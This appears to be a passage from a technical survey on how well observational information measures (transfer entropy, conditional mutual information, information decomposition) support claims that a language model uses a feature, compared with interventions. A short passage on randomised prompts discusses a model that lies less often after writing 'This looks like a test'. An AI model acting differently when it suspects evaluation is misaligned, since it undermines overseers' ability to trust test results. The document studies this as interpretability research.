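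The formula correctly gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 for both u = 1 and u = 0. This result depends entirely on the two middle rows of the table, where u and v disagree and the output follows v. If the output copied u instead, those two rows would have the opposite outputs, and the formula would give 1 for u = 1 and 0 for u = 0. Conditional mutual information also distinguishes these two cases. Once v is known, u and y share 0 bits if the output copies v, and 0.47 bits if it copies u.

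### When the feature never varies on its own

Now let u always equal v. The two middle rows disappear, and the formula asks for the output on prompts where u is 1 and v is 0, although there are no such prompts. This violates positivity, the condition that every value of the feature occurs together with every value of the variables we adjust for. We are left with

P(y=1|do(u=1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (unknown)

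which could be anything from 0.5 to 1. A model that copies v has the value 0.5, a model that copies u has the value 1, and both produce exactly the same records. Collecting more prompts doesn't help. Nor does assuming that the output is a weighted sum of u and v, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

Conditional mutual information now gives 0 bits for both models. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, point out that this has to happen whenever one variable is a copy of the variable we condition on, however strongly it influences the outcome. (The same zero is behind the best-known failure of transfer entropy, in which two processes copy each other.)

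An effect inferred from the records can even have the wrong direction. In an example from Forré and Mooij, v is again a fair coin and u copies it. The output is 1 on 25% of the prompts where both are 0 and on 37.5% of the prompts where both are 1, so in the records the chance of a 1 rises with u. For the combinations that never occur, the mechanism would give 75% (u = 0, v = 1) and 12.5% (u = 1, v = 0). Averaged over v, raising u from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the chance of a 1 from 50% to 25%.

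*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives two systems that differ in how much u affects the output. In both, W is a fair coin flip, which we can think of as the prompt, and u and v are copies of W. In one system, the output copies u. In the other, the output copies u when u and v agree, but is a new coin flip when they disagree. Since u and v always agree, the four variables have the same joint distribution in both systems.

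Ay and Polani measure the effect of u by how much information setting it gives about the output when v is also set. If the output copies u, this is 1 bit. For the other system, suppose we set v to 0. The output is then 0 if we set u to 0 and a coin flip if we set u to 1. If we choose the two settings of u equally often, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing u leaves 0 bits or 1 bit of uncertainty, an average of 0.5 bits. The flow is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits (exactly ¾ log₂ 4/3), and it is the same if we set v to 1. A third system, in which the output copies v, has the same joint distribution, but its flow from u is zero.

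These flows are well defined even though we can't learn them from the records, because we can run the network with any combination of activations. This is less clear for people. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions the philosophical difficulty of thinking about what would have happened to someone under a treatment that people like them never receive.

### How a real layer compares

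The prompt determines every activation, so each prompt gives only one value of u, and positivity fails completely if we adjust for the prompt. Adjusting for the rest of the layer could work only if prompts that match on it sometimes differ in u.

Two prompts almost certainly never give vectors that differ only along u. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, before and after training. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector in any model or layer they tested. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions either. The theorem concerns the whole vector, whereas positivity concerns the vector with u removed. But two prompts that differed only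 along u would have to agree exactly in thousands of other dimensions, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

So the remainder identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines u. Once the remainder is known, u and the output therefore share 0 bits of information, whether or not the model uses u. The comparison that gave the right answer in the first toy case gives zero for every feature in a real layer.

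Leaving the remainder out of the calculation doesn't help either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to a model's output distributions, so these also identify the prompt. If y is the exact probability distribution over next tokens, the mutual information between any feature and y equals the feature's full entropy, which is the maximum possible, even if the feature has no effect on the output.

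In practice, a researcher might accept approximate matches and compare prompts whose remainders are similar. To test whether this could work for a real feature, one could train a classifier to predict the feature from the rest of the layer. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies a condition called strict overlap, which requires that, for some fixed η above zero, the probability that u is 1 lies between η and 1 − η at every value of v. It shows that under this condition no classifier can predict u from v with an accuracy above 1 − η. In the first toy case, η is 0.1 and the best guess is right 90% of the time. If the classifier for a real feature is right 99.9% of the time, η is at most 0.001, and very few prompts can contribute to the comparison.

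Strict overlap is also harder to satisfy in wider layers. If u is 0 and 1 equally often and η is 0.1, a result in the same paper implies that the whole remainder can supply at most 2.54 bits of evidence about u on average, measured as the relative entropy between the remainder's distributions for the two values of u. The coin v in the toy case supplies all 2.54 bits by itself. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the other 4,095 could supply an average of only about 0.0006 bits each.

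Real models seem to be far more redundant than that. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, reports that a model reads the same information from more than one token, using different features at each. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. So we should expect the rest of a model's activations to predict most features of interest very well.

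We could improve overlap by adjusting for less, such as only the topic and format of the prompt, but this brings back the original problem because the output may depend on something we left out. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a general tension in observational research, where each additional variable makes hidden confounding less likely but overlap harder to satisfy. Ideally, we would adjust only for the parts of the layer that affect the output, but to do that we would already need to know whether u is one of them.

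### A whole layer at all positions

Suppose we ask about the whole layer instead of a single direction. Let h be the residual stream at every token position after some layer. The later layers compute the output distribution from h and from nothing else, so we can write it as a function g(h). When a prompt produces the state h, the output distribution is g(h). When a researcher sets the layer to h, the later layers receive the same numbers and again return g(h). For every state that occurs, therefore,

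P(y|h) = P(y|do(h))

and observation is as good as intervention. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, derive the underlying property from the equations of the transformer. They also tested it by moving complete states between prompts from different tasks, in models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, the resulting output distribution was identical to the one that belonged to the transplanted state.

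The result holds only when every position is included. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how instructions to avoid a word change a model's probability of producing it. Replacing the residual stream at one position with its value from a run without the instruction had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still get information about the instruction from other positions. In the last layers, the same replacement raised the word's probability by as much as 0.38 on prompts where the model had complied.

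Joshi and colleagues warn that something in an earlier layer might influence both a layer's activations and the refusals those activations predict. This warning is correct for any part of a layer but too broad for a complete layer, because an earlier layer can influence the output only through the complete layer's activations, h.

We can't learn anything about a particular model from the whole-layer result, because it would be equally true of a transformer with random weights. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, met the same problem when they took two prompts that differed only at certain tokens and copied the attention inputs at those tokens from one prompt to the other at every layer. This reproduced the change in the answer exactly, as it must in any transformer, so they treated it as a check on their code. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a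 Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream at only one position for a similar reason.

The result helps explain why a single direction is different. Setting u to 1 on a prompt where v is 0 creates the state (1, 0). In the first toy case, 5% of prompts produce this state naturally, so we can observe what the model does with it. The adjustment formula averages such observations. When u always equals v, no prompt produces the state (1, 0), so the equality between observing and setting doesn't apply to it.

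### Randomised prompts

Researchers write many of their own prompts, so they can run randomised experiments on them. For example, they can flip a coin for each request to choose between adding a sentence that says the user is a real person and one that says the user is an AI evaluator. The coin has no connection with the content of the requests, so any systematic difference between the two groups, whether in the answers or in the feature u, must come from the added sentence.

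Even if changing the sentence changes both u and the answers, the sentence may not affect the answers through u. In Ay and Polani's example, the coin W is already random, and flipping it changes u, v and the output together in the same way whether the system copies u, partly depends on v, or ignores u. Similarly, switching a heater on and off at random changes both a thermometer's reading and whether butter melts, even though the thermometer has no effect on the butter.

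The conclusion would follow if the prompt could affect the output only through u. Economists call a variable with this property an instrument. An edit to a prompt is a valid instrument for the whole layer, but rarely for one direction in it, because the edit changes the rest of the layer too.

The experiments by Gao and Gao show how much remains uncertain after an edit. They gave three language models prompts in which arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" labelled sentences by a property such as positive or negative sentiment, and the models had to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

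Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt shifted the margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. Changing one example sentence to the opposite class, while keeping its label, shifted the margin by −2.87 nats on shorter prompts. Both edits alter the activations at the label tokens and change the answer. Gao and Gao had to patch narrower sets of activations to see that the two effects take different routes. Each token has a key, which helps determine how much attention it receives, and a value, which is what an attention head copies from it. In Qwen, the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect of swapping the labels. For the changed sentence, the keys at those tokens in the same layers carried −2.35 of the −2.87 nats.

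They also replaced an example sentence with another of the same class and length. The label tokens can store information about the particular sentence as well as its class, but this edit moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, and patching activations from the edited prompt never moved it by more than 0.06. An edit can thus replace a prompt's content without any of the activation changes having much effect on the answer.

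Editing prompts can partly restore positivity. If u equals v on all natural prompts, a researcher may be able to write an unusual prompt on which they differ, and one such prompt is enough to distinguish a model that copies u from one that copies v. For example, edited prompts can separate the content of a test from the format of a benchmark. Editing prompts still can't separate a direction from everything else in the layer.

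### Reading the weights

The weights are a different kind of evidence from the records of activations and outputs discussed so far. Someone who found the equation y = v in the toy model's weights would know, without running any prompts, that the model doesn't use u to compute the output, even if u always equalled v.

In a transformer, the weights supply the same kind of knowledge. Qasim and colleagues write out each layer as an explicit function of the residual stream and fixed matrices. These equations give an output for every possible state, including states that never occur. According to Janzing and colleagues, we can't learn from observation how a mechanism responds to combinations of causes that never occur, even if we know the causal graph. The positivity requirement therefore limits only what we can learn from a network's records. We can still evaluate the equations at a state of our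 choice by changing an activation and running the remaining layers.

Without the weights, one could guess the general form of the equations and fit it to the records. The fitted equations can make predictions for states that never occurred, but the accuracy of those predictions depends on the guess. Gao and Gao used a short formula to describe how strongly certain heads attend to matching examples, and fitted its constants on prompts with twelve examples. The formula correctly predicted what happened on prompts with one example per class, which they had not used in the fitting. With the same constants, it failed on longer prompts.

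Researchers who know a large model's weights may still not understand them, because there are billions and researchers usually look at one path at a time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how a model detects that researchers have steered its activations towards some concept. One analysis ranked features by how strongly their direct path to the output favours the answer "Yes". Removing the top 200 did not meaningfully change how often the model detected the steering, and copying their activations into ordinary runs produced almost no detections. But removing fewer than 200 features whose direct path counts against "Yes" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Those features must promote detection through later parts of the network, which the direct path leaves out.

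### When a dependence does show use

A dependence between a feature and the output supports a claim of use, without any intervention on the feature, if three conditions hold.

- The output does not influence the feature. This is always true within one forward pass, because the computation runs in one direction. It can fail over a longer answer, where each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.
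- We adjust for variables that block every other source of dependence between the feature and the output, and the feature affects none of these variables. The rest of the same layer, at all positions, meets this condition in any transformer. So does the full prompt.
- The feature still varies when those variables are fixed. For one direction in a language model's layer, this almost never happens.

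If the output still depends on the feature after the adjustment, the model uses the feature on those prompts. Wieczorek and Roth (2019) follow the same order in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*. They first deal with confounding, then use conditional mutual information to measure the effect.

We can show that the model uses a feature u without full positivity. If a single value of v occurs with both values of u, and the outputs differ, then changing u at that value of v changes the output. Full positivity matters for measuring the average effect or concluding that there is none. If the adjusted dependence is zero, the model may not use u, or u may never have varied independently of v.

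A real feature rarely varies independently of everything else, so observational studies have to adjust for less and assume that what they leave out doesn't matter. That assumption may be reasonable, but readers need to know about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten interpretability papers, most of which intervened on the models they studied. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of those assumptions. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so we can't infer from it how common the omission is.

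The text a language model samples is the one kind of variable that meets all three conditions. Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times and, after the same opening words, writes "This looks like a test" in only some of its answers. Given the text so far, only the random draw determines whether that sentence appears. If the model lies less often after writing it, the sentence itself affects how often the model lies. This comparison doesn't show whether the model uses an internal feature that represents being tested. Such a feature could make the sentence more likely, but it has the same value at the end of the shared opening in every sample, so it can't explain why the samples differ.

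## Where does transfer entropy go wrong?

Causes come before their effects, so researchers who can't intervene on a system often rely on the order of events. If the past of one process helps to predict another, the first may be influencing the second. Transfer entropy measures how much it helps, in bits. It is popular in neuroscience, finance and climate science, and some researchers have applied it to neural networks, whose layers compute one after another. Systems of two or three coins can show how it fails, and most of the failures are worse inside a transformer.

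### Predicting a process beyond its own past

A simple way to look for influence is to compute the mutual information between one process now and another a moment earlier. This can be high even if neither process affects the other, because they may share a history or respond to the same input. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed conditioning on the target's own past:

T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y, past of X)

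The first entropy is the uncertainty about Y's present value given only Y's past. The second is the uncertainty that remains given X's past as well. Schreiber tested the measure on a row of numbers in which each number's next value depends on its own current value and its left neighbour's, so influence can travel only to the right. Transfer entropy to the left was consistent with zero at every coupling strength, but the time-delayed mutual information was sometimes well above zero in both directions.

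The idea behind transfer entropy is older than its formula. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed that X causes Y, in a predictive sense, if X's past improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Researchers usually test for this "Granger causality" by comparing the errors of two linear regressions, one with X's past and one without. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) notes that transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent for Gaussian variables, and Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, adds that they differ by a factor of 2. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. Transfer entropy is therefore half the logarithm of the ratio between the two regressions' error variances, while Granger's measure omits the half. If adding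 X's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits.

Transfer entropy doesn't distinguish direct influence from indirect. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects Y. X's past then helps to predict Y, although X never acts on Y directly. Sun and Bollt proposed causation entropy to deal with this case. It also conditions on the past of the third process:

C(X→Y) = I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y, past of Z)

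Once we know Z's past, X's past tells us nothing more about Y, and the causation entropy is 0.

### A bit that belongs to two sources

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) argue that neither measure captures the flow of information. Their two examples use the exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

In the example with two processes, X is a new fair coin flip at every step. Y starts as a fair coin flip, and afterwards Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁.

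| Xₜ₋₁ | Yₜ₋₁ | Yₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who knows only Y's past can do no better than guess Yₜ, since it is 0 or 1 depending on a coin they haven't seen. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. X's past removes all of it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

We can't conclude that one bit moves from X to Y at each step, because predicting Yₜ takes both X's past and Y's past, and neither helps alone. If we take the sources in the opposite order, X's past alone doesn't help us predict Yₜ, because we don't know how Y started. Adding Y's past then provides the whole bit, so by the same reasoning the bit would have come from Y.

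James and colleagues define a flow from X to Y as information in Y caused by X's past alone. By this definition nothing flows here, so transfer entropy overestimates the flow by 1 bit. A claim of use requires only that changing X changes Y. Flipping Xₜ₋₁ always flips Yₜ, so for that claim the transfer entropy is correctly above zero, but its size doesn't measure X's separate contribution.

The example with three processes is more damaging. X and Y are both new coin flips at every step, and Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ XOR Yₜ₋₁. Z's past doesn't help predict Zₜ, and adding the past of either X or Y alone doesn't help either, so the transfer entropy to Z is 0 from both. Yet changing the result of either flip changes the next value of Z. A researcher who computed transfer entropy for every pair of processes would conclude that nothing affects Z.

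Causation entropy does detect the influence. X's past supplies 1 bit about Zₜ given Y's past, and Y's past supplies 1 bit given X's past. But these values add up to 2 bits, and Zₜ has only 1 bit of entropy, so they can't be the amounts X and Y each contribute.

### What conditioning removes and what it adds

We can describe both examples with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. Redundancy (R) is information that each source gives on its own. Unique information (U₁ and U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergy (S) is available only from both together. The parts satisfy three equations:

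I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives

I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S

Conditioning on the other source removes the redundancy but adds the synergy, so it doesn't simply subtract that source's influence and leave U₁, as people often think. For transfer entropy, the two sources are the past of X and the past of Y, and the target is Yₜ. Transfer entropy is therefore X's unique information plus the synergy between the two pasts.

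| How the target depends on two sources | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Information from source 1 alone | Information from source 1, given source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sources are identical coins, and the target equals them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The sources are separate coins, and the target copies source 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The sources are separate coins, and the target is their XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

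The decomposition has its own problem, which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains. There are three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts has to be defined separately. The cases in the table are exceptions, because their zeros leave only one solution (as long as no part can be negative). The choice of definition does matter when the target is 1 only if two independent coins are both 1. Each coin gives 0.31 bits about the target alone and 0.5 bits once the other is known. A common definition sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values, here 0.31 bits, which makes the 0.5 bits entirely synergy. If we hold that two independent coins can't be redundant, the same 0.5 bits consists of 0.31 bits of unique information and 0.19 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas report that some of the requirements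 behind the rival definitions are incompatible, and that researchers have to choose a definition to suit their problem. With six or more variables, the full decomposition has too many parts to be tractable.

James and colleagues suggest that unique information might be a good measure of flow if someone could quantify it properly. It would correct the overestimate in their two-process example, but it can't correct errors caused by redundancy.

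### Swapping or alternating

In an example from Ay and Polani, two processes X and Y start in opposite states, either X = 0 and Y = 1 or the reverse, with equal probability. In one version, each process copies the other's last state at every step. In a second version, each process ignores the other and inverts its own last state. In both versions, an observer sees one process run 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other 1, 0, 1, 0.

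The transfer entropy is 0 in both versions, because each process's own past predicts its next state perfectly. But the processes exchange states in the copying version and have no contact after the start in the inverting version. A better definition of unique information would also give 0, since unique information can't exceed the transfer entropy. No calculation on the records could distinguish the versions, because every sequence has the same probability in both. Setting one process to a new state and watching the other does distinguish them. Ay and Polani's interventional measure is 1 bit for copying and 0 for inverting.

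Schreiber had found a very similar zero and considered it correct. At a certain coupling strength, one of his rows of numbers settled into a pattern that alternated between two states. The mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit and the transfer entropy was 0, "as desired", since the system was neither producing nor exchanging information. But each number's next value still depended on its neighbour through the equation, so an outside change to the neighbour would have altered it. Schreiber wanted to detect the transfer of new information, which a repeating pattern doesn't contain, while Ay and Polani wanted to know which parts of a system affect which others. Both aims are reasonable, but a claim that a model uses a feature requires knowing what the feature affects.

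### Errors from incomplete records

In the examples so far, the observer sees every process at every step. Real records are less complete, and Liang lists three ways this can produce false signs of influence.

One source of error is a hidden common cause, a problem Granger identified. Suppose W is a new coin flip at every step, and it reaches X after one step and Y after two. X's past then predicts Y perfectly, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although X has no effect on Y. Schreiber's data may contain such a case. In a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, he found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction over a range of scales, but he warned that both could be responding to a common trigger. He suggested conditioning on the trigger, which is possible only if it has been recorded.

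Another problem is recording too rarely, which can make an indirect influence look direct. Suppose X is a series of coin flips, Z copies X after one step, and Y copies Z after another. If we record only every second step, we never record Z while it holds the value that Y will copy next. The causation entropy from X to Y is then 1 bit, even though we condition on Z.

Measurement noise can also make transfer entropy misleading. If we record Y inaccurately, we don't fully know its past. Another process may contain information about that past that our recording lacks, and so improve our predictions of Y without affecting it.

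Too few observations cause errors even if the records are accurate. Suppose we have two unrelated sequences of 1,000 coin flips and estimate the transfer entropy by counting, using the last 20 flips of the source. There are about a million possible series of 20 flips, so hardly any occurs twice, and each appears to determine the target's next flip. The estimate is close to 1 bit, although the true value is 0. If we instead use the last 20 flips of the target, they appear to determine its next flip on their own, and the estimate is close to 0 however strong the source's real influence is.

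Transfer entropy can be infinite in systems that are continuous and deterministic, and more data can't solve this problem. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, compare two rules for computing V's next value from U and V, all between 0 and 1. The first adds U and V and keeps the part after the decimal point. The second multiplies the sum by 100 before keeping that part. If we know U and V to two decimal places, we can predict the first rule's result to within 0.02, but we know nothing about the second's. The transfer entropy from U is no lower under the second rule, because it is infinite under both, for the same reason that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer can be. Bian and Bollt prove that in such systems the transfer entropy is infinite whenever V's own past leaves a continuous range of next values open, and 0 if V's past determines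 the next value.

Researchers who compute a finite value have made the data coarser in some way. Adding random noise makes the value finite, but in the cases Bian and Bollt worked out, that value depends only on the amount of noise. Rounding to a grid works better. Suppose a rule multiplies a uniformly distributed number by d and keeps the part after the decimal point. On a grid of 300 cells, the mutual information between input and output is log₂(300/d), or 7.2 bits for d = 2 and 4.9 bits for d = 10. This puts the rules in the expected order, but the values depend on the size of the cells, as they do with binned activations.

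### When transfer entropy is the best available guide

In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) give the most careful defence of transfer entropy. They distinguish predictive transfer, or how much knowing the source helps to predict the target, from causal effect, or how much changing the source changes the target. They argue that transfer entropy measures predictive transfer correctly, and that many of its supposed failures come from expecting it to measure causal effect.

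They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are on or off and all update together. Under rule 54, the rule they study, a cell changes its state if at least one of its two neighbours is on. The row fills with a background that repeats every four steps, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. In the background, a cell's own long past predicts its next state almost perfectly, so transfer entropy from its neighbours is close to zero. But the cycle depends on the cells interacting, because a single two-state cell couldn't produce one that long alone, and changing a neighbour would change the cell. Transfer entropy is high only at the gliders, where neighbours bring in changes that the cell's past didn't predict.

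Lizier and Prokopenko compared several measures of the influence of a cell's left neighbour.

| Measure | Steps of the cell's own past | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 |
| Transfer entropy, also given the right neighbour | 16 | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, also given the right neighbour | 1 | 0.521 |
| Ay and Polani's interventional measure | | 0.523 |

The last two values are nearly equal. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) shows that all of these measures are conditional mutual informations, and that the interventional one differs in using the probabilities that interventions would produce. Observed and interventional probabilities give similar results when a researcher conditions on the right variables and those variables vary enough.

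Lizier and Prokopenko call transfer entropy the next best way to infer a causal effect for researchers who can't intervene, don't know the system's rules and can't use an adjustment formula. They attach conditions:

- The researcher conditions on all the target's other direct causes.
- The target's own past includes exactly those earlier states that directly affect its next one.
- The crucial combinations of causes occur in the records.

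A short circuit might start a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. If the records are missing the combination of a short circuit and flammable material without any other possible trigger, transfer entropy can't reveal the link between the short circuit and the fire.

These conditions require a lot of prior knowledge. They give the right answers for the two processes that copy or invert, but we have to know which version we're looking at to choose the right calculation. In the copying version, a process's own past isn't a cause of its next state, so we leave it out and get 1 bit. In the inverting version, its last state is a cause, so we condition on it and get 0 bits.

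Lizier and Prokopenko propose building the set of causes step by step, each time adding the source with the most significant transfer entropy given those already chosen. They leave testing this for later work. The method would fail on the three-process XOR, because X and Y both have a transfer entropy of 0 at the start, so the search would never add either.

### What plays the part of time in a transformer

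The two natural substitutes for time in a transformer are the order of layers within a forward pass and the order of tokens in an answer.

If we treat depth as time, the past of the residual stream is its state at earlier layers. The complete stream at one layer, across all positions, determines the stream at the next. If we condition on it, the transfer entropy from any component is exactly 0, as it was for the processes that copy each other. A forward pass is deterministic, and Granger excluded deterministic systems from his account of causality, as Liang points out.

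Conditioning on less doesn't give a useful answer for whole vectors either. Suppose we want to predict whether some unit is on, and its value one layer earlier leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty. As we have seen, the last token's vector almost surely identifies the prompt at every layer, so knowing the full vector at any earlier layer removes all 0.6 bits. The same would be true in a network with random weights. This is a version of Bian and Bollt's result in which the transfer entropy is limited by the prompt's entropy instead of being infinite.

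A single direction doesn't identify the prompt, so its transfer entropy can take intermediate values. But the prompt is then a common cause of the source and the target, and the transfer entropy is 0 again if we condition on the prompt.

The residual stream adds to these problems. Any component can directly read what earlier ones added to the stream, so almost everything in earlier layers is a possible direct cause. In a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, a head in the last layer has 992 heads below it. To compute the causation entropy from one of them, we would have to condition on the other 991, and no data set is large enough to estimate that by counting. The stream also carries information forward unchanged, which creates redundancy that conditioning removes. Attention probably creates synergy as well, because it depends on the match between a query and a key, which, like a match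 between two coins, may be unpredictable from either one alone.

### Looking for circuits without intervening

Researchers can intervene on neural networks, so they use observational methods there mainly to save time. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that produces some behaviour. Finding one by intervening on every possible connection is slow in a large model.

*Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, from Mechanistic Validity's online guide to interpretability methods, describes a search based on conditional mutual information. For each pair of components, the search estimates how much information the earlier one provides about the later one, given all the other earlier components that could influence the later one. It repeats the estimate on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the connections that appear consistently. The guide treats these connections as candidates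 to check by intervention, because the method can't rule out unrecorded causes.

Recording everything in a transformer would not help, because conditioning on the token embeddings (the model's initial vectors) fixes the prompt and makes the true transfer entropy 0 for every connection. Any positive estimate must come from omitted variables, an approximation or too little data. Repeating the estimate on subsamples guards against chance results but not against confounding, which affects every subsample in the same way.

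An approximation can still find the right connections if it suits the network. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts each component's activation from earlier ones by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. This resembles Granger's approach with layers in place of time steps. On 17 tasks from InterpBench, a benchmark of transformers with known circuits, the method got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, compared with 2.98 and 3.61 for two methods based on approximate interventions. It took 16 seconds per task, while the more accurate of those two took 49. Most of its errors were missed connections.

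This is good evidence that regression can work as a search method in networks with sparse, known circuits. Yin and colleagues don't claim that their coefficients measure causal effects. They note that activations are deterministic, so the regression's residuals are errors of the linear approximation, not random noise. The penalty also can't distinguish between two features that always have equal values, since it stays the same however a positive coefficient is divided between them. When they applied the method to GPT-2 small, using features from sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions), it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They consider this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of word often appear in the same sentences, which would make the text a common cause.

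### Tokens as time

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues use token position as time. They had several language models write answers of 100 tokens and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each answer. They computed synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads with an extension of partial information decomposition to processes in time. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

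These values don't show that one head influences another. A head can affect the same or an earlier layer at the next token only through the token the model writes. All the heads also respond to the same text, so the text is a common cause of their activity. The results also depend on the definition of redundancy. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study defined redundancy as the smaller of two mutual informations. In the basic two-source case, this definition always leaves the weaker source with no unique information.

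The evidence that the synergistic heads matter comes from interventions. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random or redundant heads. These results suggest that the ranking picks out important heads, but they don't show that synergy makes those heads important. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the random heads were not, so layer position could also explain the difference.

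Transformers can also be used to measure transfer entropy in other data. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) points out that predicting the next token from earlier ones is closely related to estimating transfer entropy. Such an estimate describes dependence between sequences, not the use of a feature inside the model.

### A "transfer entropy" that is an intervention

Earlier work used transfer entropy to improve the training of neural networks. *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks* (2017) used it to decide where to add feedback connections, conditioning on the neurons in the layers between. *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2021) notes that this conditioning generally lowers the values for distant layers. *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2024) made smaller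 changes to the weights where transfer entropy between layers was high. These uses only require that the network learn better, whether or not transfer entropy measures influence.

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, use the name for something else. They wanted to remove attention layers from DeiT-B, a transformer that classifies images, with as little harm as possible. Their "transfer entropy" from an attention layer to the output layer is

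TE = H(output layer) − H(output layer, with the attention layer masked)

Masking a layer here means replacing it with one that passes its input on unchanged, then running the network again. The second term is the entropy of this different network, although it looks like a conditional entropy. The measure is therefore the effect of an ablation, and the objections to inferring causes from observation don't apply to it.

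The score is still a crude measure of effect. Lin and colleagues estimate entropy by summing the logarithms of the standard deviations of the layer's channels. If masking a layer reversed the sign of every output channel, the standard deviations would stay the same and the score would be 0, even though the output had changed. The score can also be negative, which is impossible for real transfer entropy.

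Transfer entropy did work for choosing which layers to remove. Lin and colleagues used it to remove 5 of the 12 attention layers without losing accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, while removing 4 at random lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.9%. But they phased the layers out over 300 rounds of training, during which the rest of the network could learn to do without them, so the original network may well have used all 12.

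## How do intervention-based measures of information work?

Setting a variable in an experiment can show that it has an effect, but to express the size of that effect in bits, a researcher also has to decide which values to set, whether to set other variables as well, and what to compare the result with. Three published measures differ in these choices, and their values for one variable in a four-variable system range from 1 bit to −1 bit.

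In Ay and Polani's system, W is a fair coin flip, X and Y each copy W, and Z is X XOR Y. The arrows from W to X and Y, and from these to Z, form a diamond. X and Y always match, so Z is always 0 and has no mutual information with any variable, conditional or otherwise. But the rule for Z depends on X, so if we flipped X and left Y alone, Z would change to 1.

For a language model, we can think of W as the prompt, X as a feature, Y as the rest of the same layer at all token positions, and Z as the output.

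### Information flow

How much does the value of X tell us about Z if we set X at random? Ay and Polani compare this to tracing a river with a dye that the water doesn't normally contain. Wherever the dye turns up, the river must have carried it there. Likewise, if we choose X by a random draw that has no connection with the rest of the system, any information that the draw gives about Z must come from X's effect. They define the information flow as

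I(X→Z) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_z p(z|do(x)) log₂ [ p(z|do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(z|do(x′)) ]

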